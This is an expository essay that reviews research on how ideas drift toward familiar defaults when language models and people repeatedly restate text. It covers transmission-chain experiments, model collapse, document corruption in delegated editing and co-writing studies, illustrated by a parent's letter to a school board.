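People and models often learn from several sources. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulates a large population in which each learner receives several messages, possibly from people with different ideas, and must settle on one idea. Suppose two ideas start out equally common, the favoured one has a prior of 0.6, and each learner receives three messages that are each right 95 percent of the time. The favoured idea then ends up with more than 98 percent of the population. If all three messages come from one person, it ends up with 60 percent, as the theorem predicts.

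The favoured idea takes over only if more than about 45 percent of the population holds it at the start. Otherwise, the other idea does. This is because learners assume that all their messages come from a single source. If two messages support one idea and a third supports the other, a learner who assumes a 5 percent error rate regards the majority view as 19 times better supported, although it is only twice as common in the sample. Whichever idea is ahead therefore gains at every step. Smith notes that learners who allowed for several sources might restore the original result.

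In another simulation, the learners overcount evidence that they share. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) imagined 12 jurors who have heard the same trial and each think there is a 60 percent chance that the plaintiff should win. They vote in turn on a notepad, and each can read the previous vote from the marks it left in the paper. If they treat that vote as independent evidence that is 90 percent reliable, the probability of a vote for the plaintiff rises to about 67 percent. The previous juror's vote was based on the same trial, so the jurors are counting the trial evidence twice.

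Something similar could happen if two models learned from much the same text. The second model might treat a summary about stress as confirmation of what it already expected, even though the first model wrote that summary only because it had the same expectation. This is an inference, because the simulation didn't include language models.

### Contact with the original

Learners can also check what they hear against the world. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) showed that if the things people talk about are themselves evidence for some languages over others, the chain settles near the average posterior given those things, rather than at the prior.

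One experiment tested this with chains of 20 people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The first person in each chain learned words assigned at random. In one version the squares fell into clearly small and large groups, and the words came to separate them by size. In another the groups were dark and light, and the words came to separate them by shade. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the final languages scored about 0.70 for the grouping in their own squares and less than 0.1 for the other grouping. Each version had only two chains, but the two agreed.

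A chain can even gain knowledge this way. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment with video games that the players had never seen. Each of the eight people in a chain had only two lives and then wrote advice for the next player. Performance rose along the chain about as quickly as it did for single players with unlimited lives. Each player could test the advice by playing, so mistakes in it didn't have to be passed on.

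When models restate a text, the original plays the role of the world. Suppose every model in the chain reads both Ruth's letter and the previous summary, and the letter is as strong evidence for marking as one message from a source that is right 90 percent of the time. Each model then starts from a probability of 0.5 for her idea instead of 0.1, and the chain settles at 0.5. If the letter is as clear as a message from a source that is right 99 percent of the time, the chain settles at about 0.92. Passing the original along therefore works well against drift over many steps, although it can't help a model that misreads the letter.

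### Chains of unlike learners

So far, every learner has had the same prior. If their priors differ, we might expect the chain to end at the average of those priors. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which each learner sees ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and writes ten more for the next learner. Flexible learners expect 67 percent of sentences to follow the rule, but they hold this belief loosely, as if they had seen only three sentences before. Stubborn learners expect 9 percent to follow it and hold that belief more firmly, as if they had seen eleven sentences.

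In an equal mixture of flexible and stubborn learners, the average expectation is 38 percent, but the chain settled at 27 percent. The flexible learners ended up following the rule 36 percent of the time, far below the 67 percent they expected. The stubborn learners' rate rose only from 9 to 17.5 percent.

The one-step model explains the number. With ten real sentences and three imaginary ones, the flexible learners keep 10/13 of a deviation from their default, so their w is 0.77. The stubborn learners' w is 10/21, or 0.48. In the long run, each default counts in proportion to 1 − w:

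(0.23 × 67 + 0.52 × 9) / (0.23 + 0.52) ≈ 27

So the learners who change their input the most have the most influence, and even a small minority of them can sway the population. In another simulation, 95 percent of the learners had no bias and 5 percent had a very strong bias in favour of the rule, and the population followed the rule almost 80 percent of the time. When the learners always picked the most likely hypothesis, nearly everyone ended up following the rule.

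This suggests what might happen when people and models restate each other's text, though that is an inference from simulated learners. Suppose a model has a default of 10 minutes of homework and a w of 0.6, while people have a default of 50 minutes and a w of 0.9. If they handle the text equally often, its figure settles at (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 50) / 0.5, or 18 minutes, which is below the midpoint of 30. Careful editors would therefore influence the result less than a careless model, though a person with fixed opinions would influence it more than a faithful model.

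The simulations don't settle what happens in real communities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on iterated learning still lists the effects of mixed biases as an open question.

### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem to estimate a model's prior. If a chain ends at the learners' prior, running a model in a chain should reveal the model's own. They told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and they asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each of several quantities, including film lengths and cake baking times.

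The chains settled, and the results mostly resembled priors that psychologists had used the same method to find in people. GPT-4 did better than people at estimating how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, which people tend to overestimate. On three of four measures, the priors from the chains also predicted GPT-4's separate answers to questions about cause and effect better than two standard assumptions did, though often by a small margin. The method works only if the model behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner that samples from its posterior, which Zhu and Griffiths state as their main assumption.

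*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) found that this assumption can fail. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program used this prediction to generate the next ten flips, and the process was repeated to form a chain. The chains ended near 0 or 100 percent heads, as if GPT-4 had a prior that most coins are completely biased.

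Cui and Yu point out that a model without any such belief could produce the same result. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips might include 8 heads, or 6, and the number keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a coin with a predicted 0 percent chance of heads never lands on heads. The extreme result comes from the procedure and gives a false picture of the prior.

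The test is to vary the starting point. A chain of sampling learners eventually reaches the same distribution from any start, while the copying model ends at all heads with a probability equal to the share of heads it started with. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the copying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each ended up with the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it was centred on a fair coin. On the lifespan task, no model's final distribution depended on the starting point. Whether a model behaves like the theorem's learners can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

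Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the result reflects a real prior either. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every starting point, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so all heads was the only place they could get stuck. Cui and Yu don't think this shows a prior that coins always land on heads.

Even a genuine prior may be less bland than the worry about familiar ideas suggests. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and had BERT, an older language model, fill it in. This produced a wide range of sentences whose word frequencies were close to those of the training text, though with somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs. But BERT was not told to preserve the original sentence's meaning, as a model summarizing Ruth's letter would be.

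This difference makes it hard to apply the theorem to restatement. A man's age is weak evidence of how long he will live, so the prior can strongly affect the answer. An 800-word letter gives much stronger evidence of what its author thinks, and a model can copy her key sentence. A chain of good paraphrases might barely drift, or it might stop at a wording that every later model keeps, and so never reach the prior. The theorem gives a reason to expect drift toward the prior, but only experiments with actual text can show how far and how fast chains drift, and whether they reach an attractor.

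### When the model learns from its own output

In all of these chains, the model stays the same and only the text changes. Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, which changes the prior. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats both practices as iterated learning. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's summary of the result, if models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from text in a prompt, repeated rounds steadily strengthen the biases in their prior. This need not be harmful, since a bias toward correct arithmetic would strengthen too.

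Models retrained on earlier models' output can lose ideas permanently. Suppose a model expresses a rare view in one of every 1,000 texts, and the next model learns only from a sample of 1,000 texts. The chance that the sample omits the view is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it does, the next model and its successors may never produce the view. In a chain of fixed models, by contrast, the view keeps its prior probability and can reappear. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the progressive loss of rare material through retraining. Zhu and Griffiths's method avoids it because GPT-4's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never change.

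Guo and colleagues studied collapse over ten generations with two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each generation, they had a model write 50,000 passages and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Rare material disappeared first. By the tenth generation of Llama 2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of their original variety, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular, so "wrung" became "wringed", while the more common "went" mostly survived.

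Clefts, such as "It is the marking that I object to," were among the first constructions to disappear. Writers use them to contrast what they mean with what a reader might assume, which is what Ruth needs to do. The study suggests that retraining could make opinions like hers harder to express clearly, though it doesn't show that the opinions themselves disappear.

One of Guo and colleagues' measures, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, didn't change steadily. In Llama 2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose before falling when they started from artificial text that was already very regular, so the early rise wasn't just from cleaning up messy data. They argue that learning favours regular patterns at first, but that without any pressure to communicate, the useful structure eventually breaks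 down too. Ren and colleagues' result predicts steady strengthening instead. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining, because the earlier experiments had left the models' weights fixed.

When a larger model kept the 70 percent of passages that did best on tests of question answering, consistency and summarization, the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation, compared with 0.33 for a random 70 percent. Discarding text therefore helped only when the choice depended on whether the text communicated something. Guo and colleagues also cite research in which developers avoided collapse by adding new output to the original human text instead of replacing it. The equivalent in a chain of fixed models is to give every model Ruth's original letter.

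## What happens when models restate one another

Researchers run models in transmission chains to test whether repeated restatement adds to the shift toward familiar ideas. Each model sees only an instruction and the previous model's output.

Much of the method comes from *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, by Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024). They passed 20 human-written texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, through chains of 50 steps, with each step starting from the previous output. Depending on the chain, the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each text and instruction five times with each of six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, and used software to score every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

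One of the texts is a furious comment by a Vietnam veteran to someone who had called him a liar and mocked his service. It begins, "You are certainly no friend of mine." After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the insults have turned into mild criticism, and the writer says he needs "to end our friendship" because the other person won't apologize. But the veteran had denied that they were friends. Ending a friendship is a more familiar reason to write such a message, so the model seems to have pulled the text toward a familiar idea, though this is one example from an old model. Under the other two instructions, nothing of the original remained. One chain ended with advice on forming genuine connections, and the other with a farewell to a friend who had died.

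### Finding the attractor

For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the score of the final text against the score of the original and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

The slope, s, is the share of the difference between two originals that remains at the end, and I is the intercept. If we put the final text through another 50 steps, the same line predicts the next result. The score stops changing when the line gives back the number we put in, so that x = I + s × x. Solving for x gives

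attractor = I / (1 − s)

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach this value. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. At a strength of 0 there is no attraction, and at 1 every text ends up with the same score, whatever its starting score. This is the one-step model with the attractor as m and s as w, except that each step is a chain of 50 restatements.

Attraction was stronger when instructions were looser. It was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to rewrite texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, attraction grew with the amount of change they asked for.

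Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and they were close to zero, which is what most developers want. In two models, training after pretraining seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity but weaken it for reading difficulty.

The formula gives an attractor whenever s is below 1, but noise in the original scores can also lower s, as in regression to the mean. It also allows for only one attractor, but in the Llama chains the positivity scores split into two groups, and a point between them would describe few of the texts. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first 10 steps, and the texts moved toward the predicted attractors by step 50. However, none of the four properties measures whether an idea has become more common.

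### A hundred steps with one model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara look more closely at content. They ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. At every step, they prompted the model to share "the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After the last step, the model rewrote the result for a human reader.

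The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 facts survived. The city's name survived in every chain, but the council's 6-to-3 vote survived in only 30 percent of them. Most quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared, and about half the hedges were gone after one step.

The final versions had about 50 words because the model mostly deleted facts without replacing them with more typical ones. This loss is not in itself a pull toward the familiar. But Ruth's meaning depends on one reason and one aside, and a chain of restatements that keeps names and sums of money but drops claims and qualifications could easily lose both.

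The experiment on certainty is a better test for a pull, because some of the original texts were more assertive than the final versions and others were less. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, from one that called the connection "speculative" to one that called it "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts spanned 4.81 points at the start and 0.60 after 100 steps, when all ten were near 4.4.

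These figures are enough to estimate the line. The slope is about 0.60 / 4.81, or 0.12. With the attractor at 4.4, the intercept is 4.4 × (1 − 0.12), or about 3.87, so

final ≈ 3.87 + 0.12 × initial

A text that starts at 2.4 should gain about 1.8 points, and the two most hedged texts gained 1.7 on average. A text that starts at 7.2 should lose about 2.5, and the three most assertive texts lost 2.3 on average. The reported 98.5 percent fall in variance also fits, because a slope of s multiplies the variance by s², about 0.015 here. The attractor's strength is 0.88, so a reader of the final text could hardly tell whether its author had been guessing or certain.

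All ten texts were about sweeteners, though, so 4.4 may be the model's default for that topic only. For the claim that smoking causes cancer, the default might be much more assertive. Some of the originals were also absurd. The most assertive one called questioning the power of sweeteners "pure delusion", and a reader is better off with a calmer version.

### Which arguments survive

Another text described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data and said that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three perspectives remained on average (0.91), and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 percent. The original reported what different people think, while later versions were more likely to explain the issue as a framework, sometimes in a numbered list. They rarely recommended a position. Ghafouri and Ferrara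 counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have counted some good paraphrases as losses.

The next experiment comes closest to what would happen to Ruth's letter in a digest with 299 others. Each text presented two "strong" and two "weak" arguments about either allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes or letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. For apartments, the strong arguments were about housing costs and neighborhood character, and the weak ones were about carbon emissions and local democracy.

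After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25 percent of their key phrases and the weak ones 14 percent. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. When models restated each argument separately, the strong ones had little or no advantage. The argument about emissions kept 34 percent of its phrases when restated alone but only 14 percent when restated with the others, while the argument for free speech kept 18 percent alone and 27 percent with the others.

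Ghafouri and Ferrara call this a quality filter. But in the research they drew on, an argument's strength depends partly on how readily it comes to mind, and they chose housing costs as a strong argument because people bring it up spontaneously. The model may therefore have kept the familiar arguments, whether or not they were better. Ruth's point about marking would count as weak by this definition because few people would think of it. It would also compete with many letters about stress.

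When the arguments appeared with others, the weak ones lost an average of 15 percentage points and the strong ones lost 3. With only eight arguments in total, this difference was not statistically significant, and repeating the chains doesn't add new arguments. Showing that familiarity is the cause would take many more pairs of common and unusual arguments, matched for quality.

### Emotion and the final rewrite

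Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, from a flat announcement to one full of capital letters and exclamation marks. All five became calmer as models restated them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the flattest from 2.30 to 1.06. Because even the flattest version lost emotion, this looks more like a one-way push toward calm than a pull toward a middle level, although a pull toward a default near the bottom of the scale would have the same effect.

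In a separate test, each post expressed a different emotion. A model judged which of the five emotions best described the text after 100 steps, and again after the final rewrite for a human reader. The table shows how often it still chose the original emotion.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
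| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

After the 100 steps, most of the posts about disgust had become posts about hope. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, so some of these may have been bland rather than hopeful. Anxiety barely changed over the 100 steps, but a single further rewrite then turned more than half of the anxious posts into hopeful ones. The prompt for that rewrite named a human reader instead of another AI agent, and it dropped the instruction to give only the important parts. The same final rewrite had made almost no difference to the library article.

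If an angry parent's letter to the school board passes through a chain of models, the last model, which turns the digest into an agenda item, could hide more of the anger than all the models before it. An experiment that stopped before this step would miss that change.

### What readers gained and lost

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how such changes affect people by having about 200 participants per experiment read either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains. Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the final version. Most of the second group knew how much the city would spend on the plan, but almost none could name the councilman who had opposed it. They also rated their version as less informative, so they had some sense that it was incomplete.

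Readers preferred the final versions of the sweetener texts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the credibility of the hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of the assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also thought the new level of confidence was more appropriate. The originals were artificially hesitant or boastful, so these results don't necessarily mean that polished text fools people. But readers who see only the final version get no warning that the author was much less sure, or much surer, than the text suggests.

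The other texts became less appealing to readers. Their agreement that the text about the university speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, and they found the emotional posts less genuine. Support for the library plan and for hosting the speaker was still about the same in both groups, though people who had read the final version about the speaker were less confident in their position.

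### When the change happens

A chain of 100 models is far longer than anything a school board would use, but most of the loss came early. About two thirds of the facts in the library article were gone by step 20, and few disappeared after that. If the same loss had been spread over all 100 steps, with each step removing the same share of the remaining facts, 21 of the 26 would still have been there at step 20. The number of perspectives in the text about personal data also fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Only the language of frameworks and instructions kept increasing.

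The loss may slow because a text of 50 words has little left to cut. Another likely reason is that later models receive text that already resembles what they would write. Either way, w is low for the first few restatements and close to 1 after that, so the first summary of Ruth's letter may matter more than the next ten.

Testing a model on a single rewrite can still mislead about how it will behave in a chain. Perez and colleagues found that the scores at the end of a chain usually came from a different distribution than the scores after one step, particularly with the looser instructions. For one of their texts, Mistral 7B's version was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

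### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps earlier, instead of moving further from the original. In one original sentence, the filibuster, a way to block votes in the US Senate, prevents 51 senators "from steamrolling the opposition". In GPT-4o mini's seventh version, the filibuster is a "safeguard" that stops them from "dominating the minority". In the eighth, it is a "protection" that stops them from "overpowering" the minority, and in the ninth it is a safeguard against domination again.

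The instruction to paraphrase explains much of this repetition. A paraphrase has to use different words for the same meaning, so if the most likely paraphrase of A is B, the most likely paraphrase of B may well be A. When the researchers also showed the model the version before the current one and required something different from both, it rotated among three wordings. The cycles grew stronger when the researchers generated ten candidates at each step and continued with the most probable one, and weaker when they chose a candidate at random.

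The alternation continued even when Wang and colleagues switched among four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, during a chain. This is some evidence for step 3 of the argument, that different models share much the same default, at least for wording. The one-step model predicts that mixing two models always produces an attractor between those of the separate models. Perez and colleagues mixed two models and found that the attractor often lay there, but not always.

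An attractor in wording can help preserve an idea. Wang and colleagues found that the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve more of the original meaning, and that after the first paraphrase the models mostly replaced words with synonyms. The claim about the filibuster survived nine rounds, although the vivid word "steamrolling" did not. If the first paraphrase of Ruth's letter correctly says she wants schools to stop marking homework, later ones may alternate indefinitely between "marking" and "grading" without changing her argument.

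In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model repeatedly change small computer programs, and it kept returning to the same few structures even though many others were available. Over 300 steps, the typical chain had about 10 different program structures. When a simple procedure made random changes instead, it produced about 143 per chain. The repetition in the model's chains therefore wasn't due to a lack of alternatives, which is one possible explanation for repetition in chains of sentences.

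The result depended heavily on the prompt and the model. One model produced an average of 140 structures when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure, and GPT-5 Mini with extended reasoning produced up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues wanted the programs to change, so their chains show a lack of variety and don't measure fidelity. The chains still suggest that convergence is a common default that some prompts and models largely avoid.

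### Damage without a pull

Errors can also build up without making a text more familiar. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 fields such as accounting, music notation and cooking. Each task is paired with another that undoes it. A model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers could measure errors without writing a correct answer for every task.

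After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Their documents' scores for matching the originals were 80.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 percent. In the chains that continued to 100 interactions, the losses slowed but never stopped, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 percent.

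Most documents stayed almost unchanged for several round trips and then lost a great deal in one, although the averages decline steadily. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for about 80 percent of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors.

The scores measure how far a document has moved from the original but not the direction, so the experiment can't rule out a pull toward familiar ideas. Still, nothing in the results suggests one. A recipe that calls for 800 grams of butter instead of 200 isn't more typical, and a chain moving toward a default should eventually stop changing. It is safer to treat this drift as a separate problem. A clerk who checks a few restatements and finds them accurate could still miss the one that changes Ruth's conclusion.

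The models also received related files that they didn't need. GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 percent without these files, though they made almost no difference over the first two interactions. A model that handles Ruth's letter among 299 others may therefore make more mistakes than one that sees it alone, although Laban and colleagues did not test piles of letters.

These results are from April 2026, and models were improving quickly on this test. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 14.7 percent. Newer models probably do better than the ones in the study.

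### Comparison with human chains

People also lose detail and certainty in chains, so some of these changes may come from retelling in general. Perez and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, in which a language model tended to preserve the same kinds of content as people do, including information that fits gender stereotypes, negative information, and information about threats and social life. A chain of clerks might also drop Ruth's point if it is dull as well as unusual.

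The preference for negative information may not conflict with the hopeful rewrites in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, because a model can keep the bad news in a story while making its tone more cheerful. Anger and anxiety also survived the experiment's 100 steps well, and most of the change came when the model wrote for a human reader. The two studies also used different models and measured different things.

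Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that models treat certainty differently from people. They write that human retellings usually make claims more certain, whereas their model also toned down claims that were too certain. But neither they nor Perez and colleagues ran human chains of their own. Both teams rely on older experiments that used other texts, often with participants who had to work from memory. A fair comparison would give people and models the same text and instruction, and keep the text available to both while they write.

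*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations that use language models to study social behaviour, criticizes chains of models for a related reason. People absorb a message, connect it with what they already believe and express it again later, while the models only rephrase the text they are given. This is a serious objection to using such chains as evidence about human rumours, but it matters less for the school board, because software that passes text between models often works this way.

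### Asking for accuracy

The clearest weakness of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment is its prompt. It asks for "the important parts", so a model has to leave some things out, and the next model in a chain has to cut further. Some of the loss therefore comes from following the prompt. The request is realistic, since people often want only the main points, but we can't tell from the results how much a model would lose if it were trying to preserve everything.

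*The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 models passed on a message, each instructed to do so "as accurately as possible". When those words were removed, the message's similarity to the original fell faster. The paper concludes that the earlier chains had been accurate because of the prompt, and that models distort messages when they aren't told to be accurate.

They also tried asking for a message that was "as inaccurate as possible" and found no statistically significant difference from giving no instruction. The two may still differ, because the estimated difference was four times as large as the effect of the accuracy instruction, but much less precise. Similarity scores are a weak test of meaning, so the experiment is better evidence that the accuracy instruction helps than of how much it helps.

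An instruction to be accurate is a design flaw in a study of models' natural behaviour, but it is an easy remedy for a school board to use. That remedy fits with Perez and colleagues' finding that attraction weakens when the prompt allows less change. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a warning against inaccuracies made some models' summaries broader. One difference is that a summary has to leave things out, and an instruction to be accurate doesn't specify which things.

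A better instruction would tell the model to keep what the author proposes, her reason, how sure she is, and any point on which she differs from people with similar views. This addresses both how the model selects material and its tendency to make that material more familiar. It won't help if the model has misread the letter, and nobody has yet tested such an instruction over a long chain of restatements.

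The instruction to be accurate also has to come early. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, about half of the hedges and reported claims in the library article disappeared at the first step, and the final rewrite didn't restore them. If the board's software includes the instruction only when it generates the agenda item, the model will accurately restate a digest that may no longer mention marking.

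## What happens when people develop ideas with a model

In a chain of models, only the first model reads Ruth's original letter. But if Ruth writes the letter with a model's help, she sees each revision and knows what she meant, so she can object to a change or put a lost sentence back. She may also come to prefer the model's version, or forget that it wasn't hers. Step 4 of the argument, that people adopt the results, depends on whether she corrects the model's changes or accepts them.

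The one-step model shows why it matters what Ruth compares each rewrite with. In the earlier example, her letter starts at 60 minutes of homework, the model's default is 10, and w is 0.6. Suppose that after each rewrite, Ruth undoes half of the change she notices. She might compare the rewrite with what she originally meant, or only with the last version she approved. The table shows how many minutes of homework readers would think she wants in each case.

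| Rewrites | Ruth corrects nothing | She checks against the last version | She checks against her original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 28 | 42 | 47 |
| 3 | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 46 |

The pattern holds for other values too. Checking against the original stops the drift partway, while checking against the last version only slows it.

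### Judging a suggestion instead of writing a sentence

An idea can shift over a conversation in three steps. The model rewords it in a more familiar way, the person judges that wording instead of working out her own, and the text she accepts becomes part of the model's next input.

Suppose Ruth types "Schools should stop marking homework because" and pauses. The model suggests "it puts pressure on families". She thinks this is true, so she keeps it and adds an example. The letter now has a paragraph about pressure, which makes the model more likely to suggest more about pressure. Ruth believes everything she has accepted, but the letter still leaves out her point about what teachers fail to learn.

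In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied these steps by having 19 people write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. An assistant built on GPT-3 offered a continuation at the cursor whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had prompted it to be either positive or critical about social media. Right after the task, an interviewer replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking.

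Many people who wrote with a model's suggestions described losing their train of thought. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than composing a sentence, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. Afterwards they made the text their own by adding personal examples or replacing "however" with "but", usually without changing the main idea.

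One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The essay ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment. Ruth could end up making the complaint about stress in the same way, since it isn't wrong either.

Suggestions sometimes influenced even the people who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote about the topic it had raised because they wanted to argue back. Others resisted more successfully, including a trained writer who typed fast so that no suggestions would appear.

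### Whether people's opinions change too

Bhat and colleagues turned to a larger, earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Participants wrote about social media with an assistant that was positive about it, one that was critical of it, or no assistant. The assistants shifted both the opinions in the essays and the attitudes participants reported afterwards, often without the participants noticing.

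Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of these writing sessions and sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or news. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were 3.97 times as high. At that ratio, a topic that would otherwise appear in 20 percent of essays would appear in about 50 percent. The odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 29 percent.

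These odds may exaggerate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the person had already written, so someone writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups is more reliable, because the experimenters chose each assistant's stance. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

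The writers took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Reading and judging suggestions probably used up much of the time they saved.

Both studies used an old model instructed to take a side, a setup Bhat and colleagues chose as an extreme case. The studies show that suggestions can steer a writer, but an ordinary model's default may steer people less. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the heavy users who wrote more neutral essays used an ordinary model, but nobody had recorded their opinions beforehand.

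Reading a model's text can influence people even if they write nothing themselves. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock pages of search results on debated issues, some with an AI summary and some without. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance. The school board is in the same position as those readers when it reads only a summary of Ruth's letter.

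### Confidence over several turns

Ruth is more likely to object if she thinks she could write the letter herself. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat window. Before each new request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone and how much they trusted the model. On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. The average participant made fewer than five requests, so each rating changed by about half a point over the session.

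Confidence stayed within a narrow range for 57 percent of people, fell by at least two points for 28 percent, and fell and then recovered for 11 percent. All three groups had started at about 6.

The people whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence was stable, and they more often made consecutive requests for edits. Their essays shared more wording and content with the model's contributions, and these people felt less like the authors. People who regained their confidence asked for feedback more often than those who didn't.

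This fits the idea that people gradually stop producing alternatives of their own, but Park and colleagues can't show what causes what. Asking for edits might lower confidence, or people who are already losing confidence might ask for more edits. The study also had no group that wrote without a model, and writing a timed essay could lower confidence by itself. Trust rose mostly among people who started with low trust, which regression to the mean could partly explain. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's position changed, and a participant could have copied many of the model's sentences while still arguing for what they believed.

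### Old text that stays in the conversation

In the third step, accepted text becomes the next input, but rejected text usually stays in the conversation too. In *DuoSketch*, Shi, Quek and colleagues (2026) observed 12 pairs in Singapore designing a portable product for commuters. The partners shared a drawing canvas, and each had a separate chatbot.

One pair designed a collapsible water bottle with solar panels, then dropped the panels to save weight and drew a charging port instead. One partner gave the new sketch to the chatbot and asked it to refine the design. The chatbot put the panels back, probably because the earlier design was still in the chat history. It removed them once the partner wrote that the pair had decided to drop them. Only two of the 12 pairs lost an agreed change this way, so it may not be common.

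A much larger experiment suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with strict requirements and forbidden moves. Repeated pressure to improve a proposal made it more complex and less faithful to the brief. For most models, more than half of the runs under pressure broke a requirement that the model could restate correctly when asked. The rates depended on which model did the scoring, but human raters found more violations than the model judge did.

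So Ruth could ask the model what her main point is, get the right answer, and still have a letter that doesn't make that point. She would have to check the letter itself. Kruthof's results show that the proposals moved away from what the brief required, but not that they became more familiar.
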